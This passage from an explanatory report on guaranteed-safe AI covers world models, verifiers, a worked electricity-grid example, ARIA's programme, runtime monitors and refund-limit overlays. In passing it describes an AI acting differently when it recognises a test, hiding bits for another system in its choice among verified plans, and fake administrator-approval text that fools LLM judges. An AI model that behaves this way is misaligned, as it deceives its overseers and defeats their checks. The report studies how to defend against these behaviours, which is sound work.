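Under this definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, though this can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty. The AI system can be of any kind because its outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them, an arrangement proponents call a gatekeeper.

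### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one does not correspond to a 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
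| 1 | learned black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | tests with randomly filled templates |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | logic in which neural networks define some terms | automated search for failing inputs |
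| 5 | none; the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | a method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | everything people want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
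| 9 | – | – | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

By their account, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level 9 verifier can be used with a level 1 world model, a simulator that nobody understands, so an assessor should ask about all three components. The refund overlay comes close to level 5 for its world model, because the claim about the overlay holds whatever customers and banks do. Its specification, a hand-written rule about one amount, is at level 3.

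### The argument that testing is not enough

Developers now judge powerful AI models mainly by testing them, including by paying people to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a system whose failure would be catastrophic, and that its developers should have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Testers can miss faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a fault that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the input that triggers it.

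Tests can support only a limited claim about a system's failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. By the same arithmetic, showing that a system causes a disaster less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without one.

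These figures are also reliable only if future conditions resemble the test conditions. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Powerful AI is also likely to create situations that no earlier test included.

The paper cites bridge building as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This precedent supports modelling more than formal proof, since engineers also relied on safety margins and experience with real bridges. Proof removes the need to test the AI system on every input, but people still have to test the world model against observations.

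Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They call proof the only hope for guaranteed control of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities), because even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) quotes their example of terrorists who want AI to help them make and spread a virus. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, biochemical design software, data-centre chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not work without a proof of safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs without them.

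Dalrymple and colleagues describe guaranteed-safe AI as one part of a research portfolio and expect narrow successes first, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### A small electricity grid

Nora Ammann, another co-author, considers electricity grids one of the good uses for guaranteed-safe AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The island grid below is invented and much simpler than any real one.

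The island's forecast demand for the next half-hour is 100 megawatts (MW). It has four 30 MW gas generators and a 30 MW battery. An AI system proposes a plan for each half-hour, and a gatekeeper carries out the plan only if the verifier accepts it.

The world model contains three assumptions:

- Demand stays between 90 and 110 MW.
- Each generator fails during the half-hour with a probability of at most 1 in 2,500, independently of the others, and then stays off.
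- The battery, if charged, replaces lost power immediately and lasts for the half-hour.

The model allows any behaviour by the islanders that keeps total demand within the range, instead of predicting what they will do. Power engineers would check these assumptions against records of demand and equipment failures.

Under the specification, the probability of a shortage in any half-hour must be at most 1 in a million. This limit should be set by the regulator and the islanders, who pay for the reserves and live with the blackouts. There are 17,520 half-hours in a year, so the limit allows up to about a 1.75% chance of at least one shortage in a year.

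Suppose the AI system proposes running all four generators and leaving the battery empty. The generators can supply 120 MW, but if one fails, only 90 MW remain. The verifier rejects the plan and returns a counterexample in which one generator fails while demand is 110 MW. The AI system then proposes keeping the battery charged. After any single failure, 90 + 30 = 120 MW are available, which is enough. Only two or more failures can now cause a shortage. Four generators form six pairs, so the probability of this is at most

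6 × (1/2,500)² = 0.96 in a million,

and the verifier accepts the plan. The theorem says that in every situation the world model allows, this plan leads to a shortage with a probability of at most 0.96 in a million. Engineers can read the whole proof, which puts it at level 10. As with a shield, nobody had to analyse the network that proposed the plan.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the lights stay on. Suppose the battery actually takes one second to respond. When a generator carrying 27.5 MW fails, the other three make up the difference from the energy of their spinning parts and slow down. If they store 275 megajoules, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, begins to fall at

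50 × 27.5 / (2 × 275) = 2.5 hertz per second.

By the time the battery responds, the frequency is low enough for automatic protection to disconnect customers. Or suppose all four generators get their gas through one pipe. A leak would stop them all, so multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

For illustration, say that the verifier has proved a risk of at most 1 in a million, and that the engineers see a 1% chance that the world model omits something that matters. The proof does not apply if there is such an omission, so the only safe assumption is that a blackout then follows. The bound on the real risk is

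0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

or about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger, with a risk of 1 in a billion, would leave the bound at about 1%. Reducing the chance of an omission to 0.1% would bring it down to about 0.1%. Once the proved risk is far below the doubt about the model, further effort should go into the model.

This is only an upper limit, because many omissions do no harm. If the engineers could show that at most one omission in a hundred would lead to a blackout, the bound would fall to about 0.01%, but that claim would need its own evidence. The 1% figure also needs evidence, and since no proof supplies it, it has to come from judgement or from a record of how often similar models have turned out to be wrong.

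Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the plan is safe for n steps, then the plan is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1% and half-hour steps, this lower bound is 95% for one day (48 steps) and 71% for a week. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Shorter periods limit errors that arise by chance, but not the error about the gas pipe, which the model would repeat every time.

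They also recommend monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model. If the island's demand reached 112 MW, the operators would know the model was wrong and could bring in more power. But monitoring would not reveal the shared pipe until the gas stopped. One critic, commenting on Ammann's response, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair objection to anyone who promises certainty, but a conditional guarantee needs monitoring because somebody has to check whether its condition still holds.

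### Whether a model can cover physics, biology and people

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in a world that we can describe only roughly. He points out that engineers used formal methods to check software for the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover, but the guarantee covered the program's logic, not the landing. He also cites a 2022 simulation that followed a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years, and that collecting the starting data might be harder than building the model.

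Ammann replies that the model has to be a sound over-approximation rather than exact, which means that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. For the island, a range of possible demand is enough, and nobody needs to know when each kettle goes on. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and treating the virus as dangerous if so. This would avoid simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. She acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

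A sound over-approximation is easy to build but hard to make useful. If the island's model allowed demand of up to 200 MW, it would almost certainly cover the actual demand, but no plan could pass because the island can supply only 150 MW. The critic who called monitoring an excellent idea also finds it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible for serious safety problems, and asks for a demonstration. A working system in a realistic setting would answer the critic better than further argument.

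In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that synthesis machines prove DNA safe for humans, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro says they meant something simpler, that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others. Proving that the machine does this requires a model of the machine and of the ways an attacker might tamper with it, but not of the human body. This proof is much more achievable, but it relies on the board to permit only harmless sequences.

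People are difficult to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues propose specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This works for the total demand of many households because it has fairly reliable limits. It is much harder when an AI system talks to people and can change what they do. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

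Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because an AI system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

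### Harms that nobody can define

A specification can be wrong even if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. On the island, a plan that ruined the battery within a month would satisfy the specification as long as it prevented shortages in the meantime.

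Ammann answers that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can forbid certain states, such as a shortage, and leave performance to a separate requirement. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. This position is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the programme attractive. The critic complains that advocates cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to explain why the programme matters, but defend its feasibility with examples from closed, well-understood domains. Ammann argues that it matters because many narrow applications could add up, and because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do.

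An AI system could also hide information in an acceptable plan. If 1,024 plans pass the verifier, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, enough to signal to another system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI system can only give that solution or decline to answer. For the island, the specification could require the cheapest safe plan and include a rule for breaking ties. The verifier would then have to show that no safe plan is cheaper, which takes more work than showing that one plan is safe.

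### Finding proofs, and what logic rules out

Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro agree that proofs about the weights of language models are impractical. In Omohundro's version of the gatekeeper, the AI system must submit a proof along with each solution, and a simple program checks the proof. The gatekeeper rejects even a safe solution if the system finds no proof for it, so the operator always needs an acceptable fallback.

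Proponents expect AI to make proofs much easier to find. Dickson grants that it may help with proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help as much with building models and gathering data. He quotes Tegmark and Omohundro, who concede that an AI may need to be at least AGI-level to turn all its knowledge into code that people can inspect. If so, the method might become available only after the systems it was meant to control already exist.

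Dickson also says that most advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé objects that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not depend on a zero failure rate, because its specifications can include probabilities of harm. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better.

Checking that a proof describes the system in use is harder when the system is a physical machine than when it is a file of weights. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesiser has the circuits the proof describes. Regular inspections would help, but companies may resist them.

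In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of a case, meaning an input and its output, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He proves that once n is large enough, a given proof system cannot establish the combined statement "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is above n". From this he concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

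The conclusion does not follow. The theorem rules out proofs of the combined statement because nobody can prove the part about complexity, but a verifier doesn't need to prove that part. Suppose a policy allows refunds of up to $500, and a customer sends a million random letters before the assistant proposes a $20 refund. The case is extremely complex, but a program can certify it, and every other compliant case, by comparing two numbers.

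No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever break a given rule. A gatekeeper can work within this limit by rejecting whatever it cannot verify, though it will then reject some safe actions. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to reason about. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is what a gatekeeper requires.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

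The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put the framework into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to its web page. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, and should finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme had three technical areas. Scaffolding was to supply tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning was to develop AI systems that could use those tools; and applications was to try the results on practical problems.

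In November 2025, ARIA stopped the second phase of the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains why in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. He also thought the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team. The £18 million reserved for the second phase went to the tools instead.

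ARIA later cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects finish. It says it did so because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper controls only the systems that people put behind it, so no proof can protect against a dangerous model that anyone can download and run without a gatekeeper. ARIA announced that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

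In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and has two areas, tooling and applications. The tools are meant to help AI agents produce verified software and other designs in large quantities. For applications, ARIA issued a call, open until 1 July 2026, for teams to build and verify security-critical components and for others to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

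In a June 2026 copy of ARIA's page, the most detailed example of earlier work concerns medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses of AI. The team was also working with companies to build and test systems. This work is useful preparation for a guarantee, but the models and the list of uses don't yet bound any risk.

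ARIA ended the machine-learning phase because other developers were advancing quickly, and it cancelled the physical applications before commissioning them. Neither decision was a response to a failed attempt to control a physical system under guarantees, so they are weak evidence about whether the original technical aim is achievable, but stronger evidence against the plan to have the whole world adopt gatekeepers in time.

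According to the new thesis, finding an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". The AI system on the island avoided this difficulty because it had time to submit each plan for checking. A network that adjusts a grid many times a second can't wait for a check, so the proof has to cover its behaviour in advance. Ammann proposes training a second network to supply a certificate. One kind, called a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of the grid, and the number must fall with every step until the grid settles. Like an inductive invariant, it replaces reasoning about whole histories with a check on a single step. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, but the check still depends on the equations for the grid.

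Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because a program's behaviour has precise rules and a model of it can leave out most of the outside world. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but people had designed that software for verification. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices among its later targets, and leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

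## Deciding whether an overlay needs a proof about its model

Nobody had to analyse a network to build the refund check, the car's shield or the island's gatekeeper. For an overlay, the argument for doing without such an analysis has four premises:

1. The promise concerns only actions that cross the overlay, such as calls to the payment tool.
2. The overlay can decide whether each action is acceptable from the record so far, which consists of the proposed action, the actions already carried out and any data the overlay can look up.
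3. Every such action passes through the overlay, and the model cannot alter the overlay or its record.
4. The overlay's code applies the rule correctly.

If all four are true, the promise holds for any model. The proof is by induction. The record complies with the rule at the start, because no action has taken place. After that, the overlay lets an action through only if the record will still comply afterwards, so the record complies after every step, whatever the model proposes. This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so a proof about them would add nothing to the promise. A better model is still useful, because it proposes fewer forbidden actions and gets more work done.

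Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this argument into a machine-checked theorem in *Containment Verification*. They represent the model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type, and prove that the surrounding software obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. Their example is PocketFlow, a small agent framework whose interface allows four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. They warn that the guarantee weakens as the interface widens. If one permitted action is "run this shell command", the overlay has to check arbitrary programs, and premise 2 fails in practice.

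Each premise needs its own support. A precise promise and a rule that code can decide support premises 1 and 2. Closing every other route to the tool supports premise 3, and tests or proofs of the overlay's own code support premise 4. Moon and Varshney also list the risk, which none of the premises covers, that the policy may not capture what people intended. The promise would then hold without giving people what they wanted.

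### What a monitor can enforce

Premise 2 rules out many promises. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one.

His argument starts from the fact that a monitor observes only one run of the program, so it must accept or reject that run without comparing it with others. The monitor also can't observe future steps. If a run is unacceptable now, the monitor must stop it even if a later step might put things right, because the program could end before that step. So if s is an unacceptable run, then s followed by t must also count as unacceptable for every continuation t. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable. A property that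 meets these conditions is a safety property.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It allows everything in the first state and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since there is a first moment at which somebody has waited too long. But a monitor can't stop time, so halting the program doesn't prevent the violation. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Schneider makes a similar point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it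 can't make the seller deliver.

He also notes that a program proved compliant needs no monitor. A proof and a monitor are therefore alternative ways to support the same promise.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also edit a program's behaviour by suppressing its actions or inserting new ones. They required the monitor to ensure that everything outsiders observe obeys the policy, and to leave compliant behaviour unchanged. An editing monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete.

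An editing overlay can hold an action and release it later, which lets it enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose the shop requires an audit entry after each refund and before the next. A refund without an entry breaks the rule, but adding the entry afterward fixes the violation. The overlay can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry, then release both. Ligatti and colleagues call the general class of properties enforceable this way renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments do. In the shop example, these are the segments that end with a completed pair of refund and entry.

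Holding back an action works only if the agent can continue without its real result. If the audit entry must include the bank's confirmation number, the refund has to come first. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email it sends. Many tool calls also return results that the agent needs before it can continue. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a gate which decides before each irreversible action, and leaves compliant behaviour unchanged, can again enforce only safety properties. The gate must also be able to compute which histories are still acceptable. Allowing it to substitute one action for another does not let it enforce any more properties.

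Within this limit, a monitor can cover a lot of what agents do. *VIGIL* (2026) applies rules to whole sequences of an agent's tool calls and makes each decision with one query to an SMT solver. A monitor can also treat releasing text as an action. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that checks an answer as it is sent to the user in pieces and withholds the piece that would complete a forbidden pattern. Such a filter can enforce rules about strings of characters, but not a rule that the text must be true.

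### When the rule depends on meaning

*What Can Be Enforced?* uses an assistant that sends email and makes payments to show the limits of deterministic rules. One policy caps how much the assistant may transfer to each recipient per day. The overlay can enforce this by keeping a daily total for each recipient and blocking any transfer that would push the total over the cap. Another policy forbids sending anything after the user withdraws access, which the overlay can also check from the record. A third policy forbids emailing personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. Code can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires a judge, usually another model.

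A stricter threshold makes a judge miss fewer violations but block more harmless actions. The paper tested 23 judges on 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of the harmful instructions, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything, because each calibration used only about half of the 35 harmful instructions and the standard formula needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate.

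An attacker can make a judge miss more violations. When the researchers added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a judge misses 1% of violations, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An overlay that relies on a judge therefore needs evidence about the judge, even if it needs none about the model it guards.

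### Five questions

A team can work out which form of assurance it needs by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the promise about actions or about meaning? A program can check a sum of money, a file path or the order of two calls. It can't check in the same way whether advice is true.
2. Are the weights available and fixed? *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that solver-based verification requires full access to a network's architecture and weights. A new version of the model generally needs a new proof.
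3. Is the network within a verifier's reach? Small networks with a few varying inputs usually are, and large language models are not.
4. Can anyone specify the set of allowed inputs? For distances and speeds this is easy, but nobody can write down the set of all questions a patient might ask.
5. Is blocking an action itself safe? Refusing a refund leaves the money where it was, whereas withholding advice from a pilot on a collision course doesn't prevent the collision.

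If the promise is about actions and blocking is safe, the overlay can enforce the promise without a proof about the model. If blocking is unsafe, the team needs either a safe replacement for each blocked action, such as one from a shield or backup controller, or a proof that the network's own outputs are acceptable. Such a proof requires fixed weights, a precise input set and a network that verification tools can handle. If the promise is about meaning, a proof can cover at most a formal substitute such as local robustness, so the team has to measure how often the system is wrong.

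| | Refund agent | Collision-avoidance network | Medical-advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No refund above the limit | The specified advice in every encounter | No false or harmful advice |
| Actions or meaning? | Actions | Actions | Meaning |
| Weights available and fixed? | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| Within a verifier's reach? | No | Yes | No |
| Input set specifiable? | No | Yes | No |
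| Blocking safe? | Yes | No | Not always |
| Assurance | Invariants and tests of the overlay | Proof about the network | Measured error rates |

### The refund agent

Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to $500 per order. The overlay records the total refunded on each order and allows a refund only if the new total is at most $500. "No order's refunds exceed $500 in total" is then an inductive invariant.

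The invariant doesn't prevent the agent from refunding $500 to a customer who lied about a missing parcel. But if the overlay also caps total refunds at $2,000 a day, such mistakes can't cost the shop more than that. A team can often handle a question of meaning this way, by accepting that the model will sometimes be wrong and putting a firm limit on the damage.

### The collision-avoidance network

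A proof is the better choice for the aircraft networks that Reluplex analysed. Engineers have the weights and can freeze them, the networks are small, and a few numbers with known ranges describe each encounter. An overlay could recognise some bad advice, but it would then have to supply good advice. To do that in every encounter, it would need something like the large table that the networks were meant to replace.

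*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines an exhaustive check of the networks with a small overlay. The researchers used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, each with a table of correct advice. They ran the trained networks on every entry in the tables and stored the entries the networks got wrong. When the system runs, a program first looks for the situation among these stored corrections and uses the network's advice only if it finds none. The combination therefore agrees with the table at every entry, and because the number of entries is finite, running the network on all of them amounts to a proof.

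The networks were right on 99.65% of entries for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. With the corrections, the systems take up about 5 and 234 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues compare this with the more than 4 gigabytes that a full table would need, and with the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight computer. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the simplified tables have only about 2 million and 36 million entries by the paper's counts. One byte is enough to store the advice for an entry, so plain tables would need only about 2 and 36 megabytes. For HCAS, the networks alone take up more than 2 megabytes. For VCAS, Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the whole system to about 21 megabytes, a modest saving over the plain table. They did not test the full-size systems, whose tables have far more entries.

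The guarantee also applies only to the table's entries. An encounter nearly always falls between entries, and the program uses the nearest one. An earlier safety net, by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout a box. These proofs also cover the points between entries, although the study fixed the speeds of both aircraft. Neither version proves that the table's advice prevents collisions.

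### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning in 2024. According to Christensen and colleagues, applicants must give measurable bounds on how well a network generalises to inputs it did not see in training. They must verify the trained network against its requirements, then verify the version that runs on the aircraft in the same way. They must also show that the network behaves stably across all operating conditions, including rare ones.

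EASA acknowledges that statistical bounds on generalisation are usually too loose for large networks. A proposed new issue of the guidance barely changes the wording of the requirement to verify the trained network, but splits the requirement on generalisation into a bound obtained in advance and a check afterwards. EASA had not finalised the new issue when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

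Formal proof is one of several ways to provide evidence that these objectives are met. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. They also report that developers have fitted machine learning into the conventional approval process for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, but only up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. More critical functions need methods specific to AI.

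The paper argues that even a poor network would meet EASA's verification objectives with a safety net, because the stored corrections would fix its errors. This resembles the argument for overlays, but here somebody must check the network at every entry to know which corrections to store. Retraining the network would make those corrections out of date.

### The medical-advice chatbot

A chatbot that answers medical questions can do harm with words alone. An overlay can't decide from the record whether an answer is true, which is why Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their guarantee. A proof about the weights would need a formal definition of a true answer. According to *Science of Safe AI*, verification often can't deal with properties of meaning because they typically have no mathematical form. Refusing to answer isn't always safe, for example when somebody describes the symptoms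 of a heart attack.

The developer can still measure how often the chatbot is wrong, much as medicine uses clinical trials and statistics to assess safety. If doctors review 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find none dangerous, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 answers are dangerous. For a service that gives 100,000 answers a month, this still allows up to about 300 dangerous ones. The estimate assumes that the doctors recognise every dangerous answer, and it applies only to the version they tested and to patients like those in the sample. *Science of Safe AI* warns that each new patient may differ from the data a model was trained on, and that the field lacks good statistical tools for models that developers keep retraining.

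An overlay can support narrower promises, such as "no prescription leaves the system without a doctor's approval". It could also restrict the chatbot to answers that doctors wrote in advance. Each answer would then be as reliable as its author, but the chatbot could still choose the wrong one for a patient.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, object to controls that check each action separately. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and to send email, but if it does one after the other, it may leak the data. The paper also describes a bank with one agent that advises on deals and another that trades. Each stays within its permissions, yet a task that the adviser hands to the trader can breach the barrier between the two departments. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments,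 so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

The objection is valid against an overlay that checks each call in isolation, but under Premise 2 the overlay can use the whole record. Schneider's two-state monitor, for example, handles a read followed by a send. For the bank, the record has to include both agents' actions.

But rules of this kind are broad. After reading one confidential file, the agent can't send any email, even one unrelated to the file. A more permissive rule would block only emails that reveal something from the file, but Schneider explains why no monitor can enforce exactly that rule. Whether information flows from a secret to a message depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what the program did send. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow, but that rule will also block some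 harmless messages.

An overlay also can't stop a harmful sequence that nobody thought to forbid, because the four premises guarantee only the stated promise. The number of combinations to consider grows quickly with the number of tools. Five tools give 20 ordered pairs of different tools, and fifty give 2,450. Removing tools the agent doesn't need may therefore do more good than adding rules.

### Actions that people need

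An overlay can satisfy its guarantee by refusing actions that people need. If the shop must pay valid claims within 14 days, a wrongly refused refund can break that obligation, and no monitor can postpone the deadline. The shop should treat prompt payment as a separate guarantee and support it another way, such as by having staff clear a queue of refused refunds every day.

*What Can Be Enforced?* measured how much refusals reduce task completion by running an agent 949 times under each of three conditions. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. With a strict judge, the gate blocked 78% of calls, 4 attacks succeeded, and task completion fell to 18.0%. With a more lenient judge, the gate blocked 12% of calls and 30 attacks succeeded, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

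Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A team therefore can't work out the effect of an overlay from logs recorded without one. These gates relied on fallible judges, whereas a correct deterministic rule would block a forbidden action on every attempt. But a refused agent may still try a different route, perhaps one the rule doesn't cover.

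### What "deterministic" leaves open

A check is deterministic if the same input always produces the same verdict. This makes it easier to test, but it doesn't make the verdict right, because a check with a wrong rule will make the same mistake every time.

The overlay's input may also come from a model. Suppose the overlay allows a refund only if the order is marked "damaged". If a language model applies that mark based on a customer's photograph, the check is deterministic, but the refund still depends on the model's output. An assessor should find out where each piece of data used by the rule comes from and who or what can change it.

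Long rule sets contain mistakes of their own. The policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules, seven of them just to protect secrets, plus lists of permitted items and exceptions. The paper therefore checks the policy itself. A language model tries either to prove that the policy never allows a given bad state or to find a sequence of actions that leads there, and Lean checks any proof. The proof is about the rules, so it remains valid when the agent's model changes.

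A proof about the rules can also be vacuous. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, a language model wrote a specification that never recorded the agent's sensitive actions. The safety condition was true only because the record was always empty, yet the specification passed every automatic check. An assessor can catch this by asking for an example of an action that the rules would block.

Simple rules are easier to analyse. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no program can always decide whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. A program can decide this for spending caps and similar rules, where counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit.

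## Writing deterministic invariants for the overlay

If an overlay checks every action against a correct rule, its promise holds for any model. A team can write such an overlay in six steps:

1. List the resources to protect.
2. For each resource, find one point that every request must pass.
3. At that point, turn the model's free text into typed actions.
4. Decide what the overlay must record about past actions.
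5. Write a rule that keeps the promise true after every action it permits.
6. Refuse the action if the check fails or cannot run.

Suppose the shop's assistant is handling an £80 order, and the shop promises that refunds on it will never total more than £80.

### Resources, routes and typed actions

The list should name what is at stake, such as the money in the shop's account, because several tools may affect the same asset. If the agent can also issue gift cards, a check on the refund tool protects only part of the money. The agent can also affect what is at stake through the text it writes. FORGE, the policy checker from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, stopped nearly all attacks in one benchmark. The few that succeeded involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that set-up.

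Some software already sends every tool call through one place. In τ²-bench, that place is a single method, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds its gate by replacing it. The new version checks any call that would change data and lets the others through. In other software, the team has to find every route. FORGE wraps the functions that run tools in several agent frameworks and the functions that send requests in two web libraries. It gives no guarantee about routes it does not wrap.

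A customer writes, "The lamp arrived cracked and I'd like fifty pounds back." Code can't apply a refund limit to this sentence, so the model must turn it into a call such as refund(order = 1042, amount = 5000). The overlay rejects the call unless the order number exists and the amount is a whole number of pence. The model may have misunderstood the customer, but the limit now applies to the same numbers the payment service will receive.

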